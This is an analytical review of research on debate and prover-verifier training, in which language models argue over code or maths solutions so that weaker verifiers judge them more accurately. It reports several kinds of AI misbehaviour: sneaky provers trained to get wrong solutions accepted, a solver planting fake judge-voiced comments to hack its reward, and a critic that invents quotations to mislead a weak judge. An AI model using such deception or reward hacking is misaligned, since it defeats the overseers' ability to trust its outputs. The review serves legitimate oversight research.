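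Under the other three protocols, accuracy didn't change with the number of layers in the verifier. This is odd if deeper verifiers can solve the task alone, as the results with a random prover suggest. A deep verifier in a debate could ignore both provers and compare the graphs itself, but apparently it didn't learn to. Such a verifier doesn't need the node-query procedure, so the difficulty of learning that procedure doesn't explain the result. The number of provers can't be the whole explanation either, because the single-message protocol has only one. Something about training under these protocols may have kept the verifier from learning to compare the graphs, even when its network was capable of it.

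The amount of data also mattered. In the single-prover dialogue, accuracy jumped when the dataset reached 10,000 pairs, which Hammond and Adam-Day describe as a phase transition. They compared the protocols at that same size, about the point where the dialogue itself started to work. Debate and isolated provers might make a similar jump with 30,000 pairs, or after more than 5,000 steps, so the comparison doesn't show whether they are useless or just slower to learn from. In their slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Hammond and Adam-Day say there is "still much progress to be made on training algorithms" and list the effects of scale among the things they plan to test.

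### How far the result carries

Hammond and Adam-Day call the task a warm-up exercise and attribute the other protocols' failure mainly to the problem setting. Comparing graphs has a natural solution that needs only one prover, so a second prover had little to add and could still make learning harder. The experiment shows that a learning verifier can lose the benefit of a single prover when it faces two that disagree. It doesn't show that this usually happens, or that the disagreement is the cause, since two provers on the same side did no better.

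The graphs are also small enough for random questions to work well. In the path example, two of the nine lines expose the lie, so the verifier soon finds one of them without an opponent's help. Random questions would help much less with the product program, where an opponent can point straight to a tie.

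## What happened when language models were trained to check code?

An opponent needs only one failing input to refute the claim that a program works. Checking code, the task in Hammond and Adam-Day's second experiment, should therefore suit debate better than comparing graphs did. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifier was GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. Every protocol did better than a verifier trained alone, but debate still did worse than single-prover dialogue and isolated provers, partly because of how the training selected its examples.

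### Where the broken programs came from

The programs come from APPS (the Automated Programming Progress Standard), a collection of 10,000 Python exercises with English descriptions, human-written solutions and tests. For each exercise, Hammond and Adam-Day had GPT-4o-mini plant a bug in a human solution. They kept the altered program only if it was still valid Python and failed at least one test. Otherwise they tried another human solution. This left 4,877 pairs of correct and broken programs. They removed all comments and set aside a tenth of the data, about 975 programs, for testing.

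The median edit distance of seven means that in at least half the cases, GPT-4o-mini added, deleted or changed no more than seven characters. In the paper's example, a counter should reset to 1 when it reaches 4, but the broken version resets it at 5.

APPS has about 13 tests per exercise, which limits how rare the bugs can be. A bug that affects 1% of inputs passes 13 randomly chosen tests 88% of the time, and the procedure then discards it. The real figure is probably lower, because test writers often include awkward cases on purpose. Even so, the dataset is likely to contain fewer very rare bugs than GPT-4o-mini was asked to produce.

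GPT-4o-mini both plants the bugs and judges the programs. With enough labelled examples, it could learn what its own bugs tend to look like. That would raise its test score but help it less in finding mistakes made by a programmer or a stronger model.

### Eight rounds of practice

The agents only exchange text, in messages of at most 150 words. In each round of expert iteration, they discuss about a tenth of the data. Each agent then trains on the transcripts that earned it a reward:

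- The verifier trains on transcripts that ended in the right verdict.
- The prover in a single-prover dialogue trains on those that ended in acceptance, including the ones where it got a broken program accepted.
- In debate, each prover trains on the debates it won.

Every round starts again from the original model and uses all the successful transcripts collected so far. Hammond and Adam-Day took this procedure from Kirchner and colleagues, and also used it to train the solo verifier, which has no prover to talk to.

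### Results for each protocol

Hammond and Adam-Day show most results in charts and give few exact values, so the table describes the results in words. "Always wrong" refers to programs the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. The last column refers to a modified training method they call "stabilised" expert iteration.

| Arrangement | Mean accuracy, ordinary training | Errors, ordinary training | Stabilised training |
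|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | Baseline | Rejects too many correct programs | Much higher mean accuracy |
| Single-message protocol | Modest gain | Rejects more correct programs than single-prover dialogue | Fewer programs always wrong |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Modest gain | Rejects more correct programs than single-prover dialogue | Fewer programs always wrong |
| Single-prover dialogue | Gain of around 11% | Rejects fewer correct programs | Fewer programs always wrong |
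| Debate | Modest gain | Rejects too many correct programs | Higher mean accuracy, and particularly few programs always wrong |
| Isolated provers | Gain of around 11% | Rejects fewer correct programs, and has the smallest share always wrong | Fewer programs always wrong |

Hammond and Adam-Day don't say whether the 11% gain is in percentage points or relative to the baseline. If the solo verifier were right 60% of the time, an 11-point gain would bring accuracy to 71%, while a relative gain of 11% would bring it to about 67%. With about 975 test programs, chance can shift a measured accuracy by about 3 points in either direction. The leading protocols' gain over the baseline is probably real on either reading, but small differences between protocols may not be.

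Isolated provers gave no improvement in the graph experiment, but here they matched single-prover dialogue on mean accuracy and did best on the always-wrong measure. One likely reason is that language models can already ask and answer questions, while the graph networks had to learn a meaning for their messages from scratch as three agents changed at once.

The debate verifier and the solo verifier had high precision, meaning that most programs they accepted were correct, but low recall, meaning that they rejected many correct programs.

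The paper reports a lower false negative rate and a high true positive rate for single-prover dialogue and isolated provers, but these are the same finding. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct programs has a true positive rate of 80% and a false negative rate of 20%, whatever it does with broken ones. Both figures measure completeness. Soundness depends on how often the verifier accepts broken programs, and a prover that always argues for acceptance could easily raise that rate.

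### How debate learned to reject

Hammond and Adam-Day's leading hypothesis starts from an asymmetry between the two debaters. The prover arguing for acceptance has to defend every line of code, while the prover arguing for rejection needs to show only one bug.

In one debate printed in the paper, from before training, the verifier rejects a program even though the opposing prover's example shows no bug. The task is to produce a row of N different whole numbers such that the medians of all unbroken stretches of the row have an average between N − 1 and N + 1. The opposing prover objects that the program never calculates any medians, and the verifier asks it for an example "further emphasizing the issue". For N = 4, the prover offers the row 4, 5, 3, 6 and lists ten medians: 4, 5, 3, 6, 4.5, 4, 4.5, 4, 5 and 4. It doesn't add them up. Their average is 4.4, which is within the allowed range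 of 3 to 5. (The last median should be 4.5, which changes the average to 4.45.)

The transcript has no label, so the program may have been broken for some other reason. But the verifier could have dismissed this objection with one calculation. It also ended the debate before the defender had replied to the example.

In a debate held after training, the verifier asks whether the program might fail in any edge cases. The defender concedes that the program may undercount when two teams have identical sets of questions. Two provers have now described a flaw, and the verifier rejects the program.

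The asymmetry shouldn't hurt a verifier that checks the claims it is given, since it can test the input on which the code is said to fail. Elasky and colleagues reproduce a debate in which an untrained judge followed up a critic's objection by tracing the code on an input that neither debater had tried. But if a verifier treats every objection as evidence of a bug, an opponent can always win by raising an objection.

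The asymmetry cannot be the whole explanation either, because the solo verifier, which saw no objections, also rejected code too often. Hammond and Adam-Day changed the prompt extensively to prevent this, but the verifier still tended to reject code that might contain a bug.

Training then made the problem worse. Suppose the verifier accepts 30 of 100 correct programs and rejects 90 of 100 broken ones.

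1. Its verdict is right 120 times, and only those transcripts go into its training data.
2. Of these, 30 are acceptances and 90 are rejections. Only 25% of the examples are acceptances, although half the programs are correct.
3. The 70 correct programs that it wrongly rejected drop out, so it never sees what it should have done with them.
4. From the remaining examples it can learn that "reject" is usually the right answer, and it will tend to say so when it is unsure.
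5. If it then accepts only 15 of the next 100 correct programs and rejects 95 of the broken ones, acceptances make up just 14% of the new examples.

Step 4 is essential. The verifier initially accepted 40 of the 200 programs, or 20%, so merely copying the 25% acceptance rate in its training data would not make it stricter. Its acceptance rate falls because it learns to favor rejection, the more common verdict in that data, even more strongly than the data does. Hammond and Adam-Day found that acceptance rates did fall in this way for both debate and the solo verifier.

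In debate, the same selection also affects the provers' training. With the numbers above, the opponent, which argues for rejection, wins 160 of the 200 debates and the defender wins 40, so the opponent gets four times as many examples to learn from. In 70 of its 160 wins, the opponent convinced the judge to reject a correct program, and expert iteration rewards those wins as much as wins where it found a real bug.

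The bias is weaker when every prover argues for acceptance, as in single-prover dialogue and the isolated-provers protocol, because the provers' pressure counteracts the verifier's reluctance to accept.

### Replacing the verdict with the right answer

To counter the bias, Hammond and Adam-Day trained the verifier with stabilised expert iteration. They split each round's transcripts into two parts. From the first part, they kept only the transcripts in which the verifier's verdict was right, as before. They kept every transcript in the second part but replaced the verifier's verdict with the true label. The second part made up 80% of the transcripts at the start of training and shrank steadily to 0%. The provers trained as before.

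With the 200 programs from the example, the first round works out like this:

| | Transcripts | Kept | Acceptances among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts only | 40 | 24 | 6 |
| Verdict replaced by the label | 160 | 160 | 80 |
| Total | 200 | 184 | 86 |

Acceptances now make up 86 of 184 examples, or about 47%, compared with 25% before. The effect lasts after the replaced share reaches zero because each round also trains on the earlier transcripts. If the verifier's behaviour never changed, acceptances would still make up about 38% of the examples collected over eight rounds.

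The method needs no labels beyond those that ordinary expert iteration already uses to decide which verdicts were right. It also puts back into the training data the programs that the verifier got wrong. When a prover has persuaded the verifier to accept a broken program, the verifier now trains on that conversation with the final verdict changed to "reject". Because the verifier's questions in the conversation stay the same, it learns what it should have concluded from the prover's answers but not what it should have asked.

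The new method largely stopped the verifier's drift towards rejecting programs. Mean accuracy changed only slightly for the interactive protocols, rising for some, including debate, and falling for others. The share of programs that the verifier always got wrong fell under every protocol, and debate did particularly well on this measure. Debate's weak result under ordinary training therefore reflects how examples were selected as much as the presence of an opponent.

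The solo verifier's mean accuracy rose a great deal. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest this is because its training now resembles standard supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns directly from inputs and correct answers. The solo verifier's transcripts contain no conversation, so replacing the verdict leaves only a program and its label.

This weakens the case for interaction on mean accuracy. The gain of around 11% was over a solo verifier whose training had pushed it towards rejecting. That verifier later improved a lot while the interactive protocols changed only slightly, so the gap must have shrunk. Someone with thousands of labelled programs who wants the highest average accuracy should first try training the verifier directly on the labels, which takes less computation than running a debate about each program.

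### How much did the verifiers learn from the provers?

Part of the benefit of talking to a prover existed before training. When Hammond and Adam-Day compared untrained models, the verifier was more accurate in single-prover dialogue than alone at all three APPS difficulty levels. They also measured how often the verifier was right on each program, and found that ordinary training under the interactive protocols left the distribution of these rates relatively unchanged. If the verifier had learned a powerful new way of questioning, it should have gone from usually wrong to usually right on many programs.

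The untrained advantage could come from useful information in the prover's answers or from pressure to accept alone. For example, a verifier might give each program a suspicion score and reject those above some threshold. If it accepts 30% of correct programs and rejects 90% of broken ones, it is right 60% of the time. If the scores of correct and broken programs follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, making the verifier less strict until both kinds of error are equally common would raise its accuracy to about 65%. A prover that always answers "accept" could produce this improvement without giving the verifier any information about the code.

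The graph experiment used a prover that sends random messages as a control, but Hammond and Adam-Day report no such control for code. A suitable control might be a prover that urges acceptance in general terms without having read the program. If the verifier did as well with that prover as with the real one, the benefit would come from pressure to accept. The solo verifier improved under stabilised training, which already suggests that making it less strict matters a lot for mean accuracy.

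The printed dialogues show little sign of clever questioning, though they aren't conclusive. As in the transcript about products, the trained verifier mostly asks for explanations and reassurance rather than outputs it could check.

### A worst-case score that favours changeable verdicts

Hammond and Adam-Day summarise the experiments in their ICLR slides, where they say their new protocols perform "favourably (and more robustly)". For code, the evidence of robustness is the always-wrong measure, which is the number of test programs on which all ten runs of the trained agents end in a wrong verdict.

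Such programs matter because repeating the exchange doesn't help with them, but the measure also depends on how much the verdicts vary:

| Chance of a wrong verdict on a program | Chance that all ten verdicts are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% |

A verifier that tossed a coin would be always wrong on only about one program in a thousand, so it would score almost perfectly on this measure. A verifier that is right on 70% of programs would score worse if it gave the same verdict every time, because it would be always wrong on the other 30%.

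This affects the comparison between protocols. Under both training methods, the solo verifier ended up nearly always right or nearly always wrong on most programs. An interactive verifier reads a different conversation each time, so its verdicts are more likely to vary. Part of its lead on this measure may therefore reflect inconsistency, although its higher mean accuracy under ordinary training shows it was not just guessing at random. Debate verdicts likewise spread out from the two extremes during stabilised training, which greatly reduced the share of programs the verifier always got wrong.

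A verdict that varies between runs is an improvement only if the verifier accepts correct programs more often than broken ones. If it accepts every correct program at least 70% of the time and every broken one at most 40% of the time, repeated runs can separate them. If it accepts some correct program 30% of the time and some broken program 40% of the time, repetition makes its mistakes more certain, even though it is unlikely to misjudge either program on every run.

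The measure also combines two kinds of failure: rejecting correct programs and accepting incorrect ones. If a verifier rejects too much, many of the programs it always gets wrong are probably correct. Debate's improvement under stabilised training could then come mostly from accepting more of these programs, which would improve completeness but give little evidence about soundness.

This test differs most from worst-case loss in the provers it uses. Soundness has to hold against every prover, but Hammond and Adam-Day tested each verifier only against the provers that had trained alongside it. Those provers had learned from conversations with earlier verifiers, and the final verifier had already trained on many of their arguments.

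A harder test, similar to Anil and colleagues' frozen-verifier test, would train a new prover against the final verifier and reward it only when the verifier accepts a broken program. If the verifier then accepted, say, 60% of broken programs instead of 20%, its good score against the familiar provers would have been misleading. A full test of debate would also need a new opponent that specialises in getting correct programs rejected, since this verifier was weakest at recognising correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day caution that their method should not yet count as a guarantee of safety.

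### Two isolated provers, but little cross-examination

Isolated provers improved the verifier here but not in the graph experiment. In theory, isolation helps because the verifier can ask both provers about the same thing and compare their answers, as in the four-clause example. But the verifier hardly does this in the two conversations that Hammond and Adam-Day print.

In the example from before training, a program works out how many students failed an exam from what each student saw of the others' results. The verifier asks one prover what happens when the students report more than two different numbers of passes, and the other what happens when they all report the same number. It then asks the first prover about exactly two different numbers, and the second whether the program could ever return more than the total number of students. The questions are reasonable, but no two cover the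 same point.

In the conversation from after training, the program compares a fraction with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. The verifier asks the first prover how the loop builds the continued fraction, and asks the second whether the order of operations has any problems. This comes closer to cross-examination because both questions concern the same loop. But the second prover can answer that everything looks fine, which is consistent with almost any explanation the first gives. In the next round, the verifier asks one prover about very large numbers and the other about comparing the two fractions. Both reply that Python's exact fractions handle this, and the verifier accepts.

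The verifier could use the provers' isolation by asking the first for the loop's intermediate values on the list 2, 3, 4 and the second for the value after the second step. If the program is correct, both should give 13/4 (3 + 1/4) for that step. Two provers covering for a bug might give different numbers, and the verifier could notice the contradiction without running the code.

Two transcripts aren't enough to tell what the verifier did in the other conversations, but the good result could have simpler explanations that don't depend on keeping the provers apart. Two provers answer twice as many questions per round and give the verifier two descriptions of the code instead of one. Both also push the verifier to accept, which offsets its strictness.

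Letting the two provers read each other's answers, and changing nothing else, would distinguish between these explanations. If accuracy stayed the same, isolation contributed nothing, but if it fell, the verifier must have been benefiting from the provers' inability to coordinate their answers. Hammond and Adam-Day report no such comparison, so their result supports using two provers on the same side more than it supports the mechanism behind MIP = NEXP.

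In the code experiment, two provers with a shared goal did as well as one. This is evidence against one simple explanation of the graph experiment, that a second prover makes learning too hard. Debate also has two provers, but it differed in having one of them argue for rejection.

### Newer models

A limited search in October 2026 found no replication of this experiment with newer models. The 2026 paper *Trust but Verify* describes *Neural Interactive Proofs* as its closest conceptual comparison but trains neither the prover nor the verifier.

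The closest follow-up on code is Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*. Its main experiments use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, as a fixed judge. A proposer writes a solution, a critic may attack it, and the proposer may reply. The judge then gives the probability that the proposer is right.

Arcadia Alignment use selection to imitate the effect of training. For each question they generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 replies to each critique. They then consider a proposer that draws several solutions and submits the one the judge scores highest. The more solutions the proposer draws, the more strongly it optimises for the judge's approval.

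On ten programming questions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, selecting solutions for a judge without a critic made the proposer win more often but lowered the share of correct solutions, because the selection favored programs that looked right to the judge. With a critic, the same selection raised accuracy, and letting the proposer reply raised it further. A proposer given a similar amount of additional text for its own reasoning did worse on these questions, so extra length doesn't explain the improvement.

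The finding that a reply helps is consistent with the debate about medians, where the verifier stopped right after a faulty objection. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't compare speaking orders, but giving the defender the last word might reduce the bias towards rejection without changing the training data.

In Arcadia Alignment's tests, an ordinary prompted critic was enough, and also selecting the most effective critiques made no detectable difference. Arcadia cautions that its samples were too small to detect a modest benefit, and that a critic trained to win might matter more once the proposer has learned to exploit the judge.

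Their judge stays fixed, so the study can't show whether a verifier would learn to dismiss bad objections. It does show that false objections can hurt the critic's own case. To save money, they turned off the debaters' hidden reasoning, and the critic often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then, the judge was suspicious of the critic and might not believe it. So not every judge of code shares GPT-4o-mini's readiness to reject.

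## What do other trained provers and verifiers show?

Other researchers have attacked their verifiers harder than Hammond and Adam-Day did, or trained larger models, but their experiments answer narrower questions. Those who trained the verifier mostly used a single protocol, so they could show that exposure to deceptive provers makes a verifier harder to fool, but not that debate does this better than one prover. Those who compared trained debaters with a trained single adviser kept the judge fixed during that training.

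### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments in 2021, training provers and verifiers on two small tasks with the single-message protocol. One was the binary erasure channel, with 16 possible messages. The other was the plus-sign task, in which the verifier sees only part of a picture made of 10 by 10 squares.

For each task, the researchers trained one verifier with a prover that always argued for acceptance, and another with a cooperative prover whose goal was the correct verdict. A verifier might have learned only to detect a "tell", a quirk in the prover's messages that happens to accompany false claims, and a new prover might not have that quirk. The researchers therefore didn't rely on training accuracy. They froze the verifier, then either continued training the prover or optimised the messages directly.

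Every verifier still accepted all the true claims. The verifiers trained with the self-interested prover also rejected all the false ones, except that in the plus task about 1% of the directly optimised messages got through. The verifiers trained with the cooperative prover accepted every false claim. (Anil and colleagues label these figures "precision", the share of accepted claims that are true, but precision can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim. The figures make sense as specificity, the share of false claims rejected, a word their captions also use.)

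This is good evidence that a verifier has to see lies in training to learn to reject them. One prover was enough, and Anil and colleagues themselves contrast their approach with debate. In their view, Irving and colleagues expected opposed debaters to make the system robust, whereas Anil and colleagues wanted the game to lead the verifier to a reliable method of checking. However, their two tasks made such a method easy to find. They also point out that a false message that would fool the verifier might exist but be hard to find.

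### Evidence that comes from only one class

Wäldchen and colleagues want the patch that Arthur sees in a Merlin-Arthur classifier to explain his verdict, so it has to be informative about the class. The hostile prover, Morgana, also helps guarantee this. Suppose half of all photographs show boats and half show islands, and Arthur answers "boat" whenever he sees a sail. Merlin finds a sail to send in 50% of the boat photographs. Morgana searches the island photographs for sails and fools Arthur on at most 5% of them. Sails therefore appear in at most 5% of the island photographs, so a photograph with a sail shows a boat with probability at least 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Without Morgana, Arthur's accuracy with Merlin would put no limit on how many island photographs contain sails.

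This reasoning can fail when Merlin uses many kinds of patch. Suppose he uses ten, each found in a different 5% of the boat photographs, and all ten appear together in the same 5% of the island photographs. Morgana still fools Arthur on only 5% of islands, but each patch is as common among islands as among boats, so it is no evidence for either. This example shows why Wäldchen and colleagues' guarantee needs assumptions to hold.

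The guarantee would mean less for code. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, the verifier already reads the whole program, and a prover writes the message in prose, which can persuade without pointing to anything in the input.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in this way for *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. The task was school mathematics, using word problems with known answers, about 100,000 of which came from ChatGPT. The prover writes out a solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. Both models belong to the GPT-4 family, and in the main runs the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. A prompt tells the prover whether to be helpful or sneaky. Each round has three steps:

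1. The verifier starts again from its original weights and learns from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The examples include solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover also starts again and trains by reinforcement learning. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
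3. The new prover's solutions join the data for the next verifier.

If a trick fools the verifier in one round, examples of it appear in the next round's data with the right label. The sneaky prover then has to find another trick, which took more and more training as the rounds went on.

That could have been a side effect of using one model for both roles, since training it to be helpful might limit how sneaky it could be. So Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers only to be sneaky against the verifiers from each round, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps after the initial round. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

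The relative size of the two models mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and led to weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this is because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they can't rule out that other training settings would have worked.

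They also found a version of Anil and colleagues' "tell". By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could almost always distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions by superficial features. Since most helpful solutions are correct and most sneaky ones aren't, a verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking for errors. By the last round, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. With a different reward, which always penalised the prover for departing from its assigned role, the two styles stayed distinct and the sneaky prover's task didn't become steadily harder.

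One variant, which comes closer to Hammond and Adam-Day's single-message protocol, has no separate helpful and sneaky roles. The prover earns reward for a high score whether or not its solution is correct. These verifiers also became somewhat more robust, so the second role wasn't strictly necessary. In the main version, the helpful and sneaky provers never respond to each other, and the verifier reads one solution at a time. Kirchner and colleagues say this is more like consultancy than debate.

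### Can people check the solutions too?

The small verifier stood in for a person, so Kirchner and colleagues also tested people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, they judged them as well as they had judged solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics and solved fewer problems.

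Training a prover only to get the right answer had the opposite effect. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem several times over and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a short account of the same work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

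The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people judged these solutions less accurately in later rounds, which suggests that solutions written to fool a small model also fool people. But the participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result.

Training a model to write legible solutions left it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports that the model solved 60% of problems after the first kind of training and 80% after the second. OpenAI says the method achieved half of the possible gain, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

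The 2026 paper tries to remove this tax by separating the solver from the translator. It used small, older models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion for the verifier, and tested them on 1,024 school problems:

| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with a translator | 56.9% |
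| One prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly lose accuracy. There is little evidence for the more important claim, that its versions are easier to check. They became shorter and more structured, and in the second round a sneaky translator took longer to find a convincing false proof, but no people took part in the tests. The 22.3% may also overstate the tax, because that prover could not reason before writing its proof, which the paper gives as another possible cause of the loss.

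### When people write the verifier's rules

Hardening the verifier is unnecessary if people can write sound rules for it. Kirchner and colleagues contrast their learned verifier with the hand-made one used for Amit and colleagues' self-proving models (2024).

For example, suppose a model claims that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, and offers as proof that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks the two divisions and the subtraction. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. A wrong answer can never pass these checks, however long the prover trains. Training can only improve completeness, by making the prover better at finding a proof that passes.

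A verifier like this could stay fixed forever without becoming a weakness, unlike the language models used as fixed judges in most debate experiments.

### Debaters who learn from winning

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, asked how training debaters to win affects the judge's accuracy. The questions come from QuALITY, a collection of short stories with multiple-choice questions. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote. Each debater writes a first speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second that can respond to it.

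The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained first on existing debates and then on debates against itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued from both. Each speech was scored by the judge's confidence at the end, and training shifted the debater towards the higher-scoring one. This process used no labels of the right answer. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were defending the right answer. Arnesen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned it on people's verdicts from earlier experiments, and then left it unchanged.

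The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before self-play to 67% after it. Over the same training, the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. Consultants trained in the same way convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear trend.

Training also changed debaters and consultants differently. After training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story. Consultants quoted 70% less, although that figure varied so much that it is barely significant. In the final version of the consultants, 98% of the quotations in the second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. The debaters who did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation was only 0.51 for consultants,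 who seem to have learned partly what worked on one particular judge.

It is less clear that the debaters helped by refuting each other. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaged over versions of the models from different points in training:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one assigned answer | 68% |
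| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side, neither responding to the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with second speeches that can respond | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point accuracy gap between single consultancy and debate come from the judge hearing both sides. The other two may come from training rather than refutation, because the debaters had trained with an opponent and the consultants hadn't. Verdicts were just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech and couldn't respond to the other.

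So this experiment supports competition between advisers more than it supports Irving and colleagues' idea that lies are easy to refute. It also relies on hidden information. Every honest quotation gives this judge information it lacked, whereas a verifier checking the product program already has all the code and needs help seeing what is wrong with it.

### Debate as a source of reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked whether debate produces a better solver, whereas Arnesen and colleagues wanted the judge to be right. Kenton also led the 2024 study of untrained judges. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts serve as the reward. Reward hacking means that the trained model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of getting better at the task.

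The solver was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was its smaller relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never changed. The tasks resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Kenton and colleagues trained the solver in three ways:

- Alone, the solver wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward.
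- In debate, a second copy of the same model criticised the solution before the vote, and earned the share of votes that the solver didn't get.
- For comparison, a third version earned its reward from the true answers.

The solver trained alone peaked at 72.6% correct answers on new problems. Training with debate reached 74.7% and training on true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the solver trained alone and the one trained on true answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed high after the peak in debate but fell in the single-prover version, where the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth as training went on. Without true answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

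The lone solver used crude tricks, inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Skill at persuading a judge carries over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a trick like this works on any problem, while a mathematical method may help with only a few.

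This is the most direct comparison of trained debate with a trained single prover outside Hammond and Adam-Day's work, but the two were trained at different rates. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate in debate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver's solutions. Slower learning could therefore be part of the reason debate's accuracy lasted. But the debaters had apparently stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy didn't fall during the long period that followed. Training a lone solver at the lower rate would show how much the rate matters. The two-point difference at the peak is also less certain than the reported 99.87% probability implies, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

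The judge was not very weak, since it could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. When Kenton and colleagues switched off its reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than 50 words, it became easier to exploit under every protocol. Debate still did better than the lone solver, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, though the reply had made no difference with the original, stronger judge.

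### What the critic learns

The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques, which swayed the judge by their length alone, and it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is the default result of debate training unless the designers restrict the players.

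Instructions to be honest had little effect. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but its reward depended on the solver losing, and late in training it rarely did. Against the standard judge, it mostly pointed to steps that the solver had really skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

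The solver improved even with a bluffing critic. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 50% of correct solutions and 80% of incorrect ones. The solver still has a reason to be right, because its correct solutions are accepted more often. But anyone who relied on that judge to pick out correct solutions would lose half of them. A debate can therefore provide a useful training signal for a prover even when its individual verdicts are poor, but a verifier has to get the individual verdicts right.

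Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics in a similar way. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They attribute the difference to easier problems, which the model could largely solve from the start. Wells and colleagues had also limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), probably to leave it something to learn.

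The critic had to learn along with the solver. In preliminary tests with ready-made critics that weren't trained further, debate matched the lone solver or did worse. Arcadia Alignment's prompted critic helped on code, but in that experiment the proposer never trained against the judge.

A further test suggests that the judge was limiting how well debate worked. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the true answers. It learned reasonably well to say whether a solution was correct, but when it had to convince the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge seldom changed them. Training the judge might remove this obstacle, but the critic would then have to adapt to a changing judge, and their experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

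### Using debate to teach the supervisor

Two other methods use debate to improve the labels that a weak model gives to a stronger one. They belong to research on weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how much a strong model can learn from a weaker teacher that makes mistakes.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) uses debate when a weak teacher labels answers to science questions from the SciQ dataset. Two helper models take opposite sides on whether a proposed answer is right and argue for several rounds. The teacher reads only their final-round explanations and decides whether the answer is valid. The strong student then trains on that decision.

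Lang, Huang and Li (2025) fine-tune the weak supervisor on data that the strong debaters generate, according to Kenton and colleagues. This lets the supervisor learn from the debates, which neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues allow during their debate training. But it also gives the untrusted models some influence over the supervisor's later judgments. If both debaters overlook the same error, or accept the same false argument, the supervisor may learn the mistake from them and pass it on to the strong model in its labels.

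## Does debate beat a single adviser when the judge is not trained?

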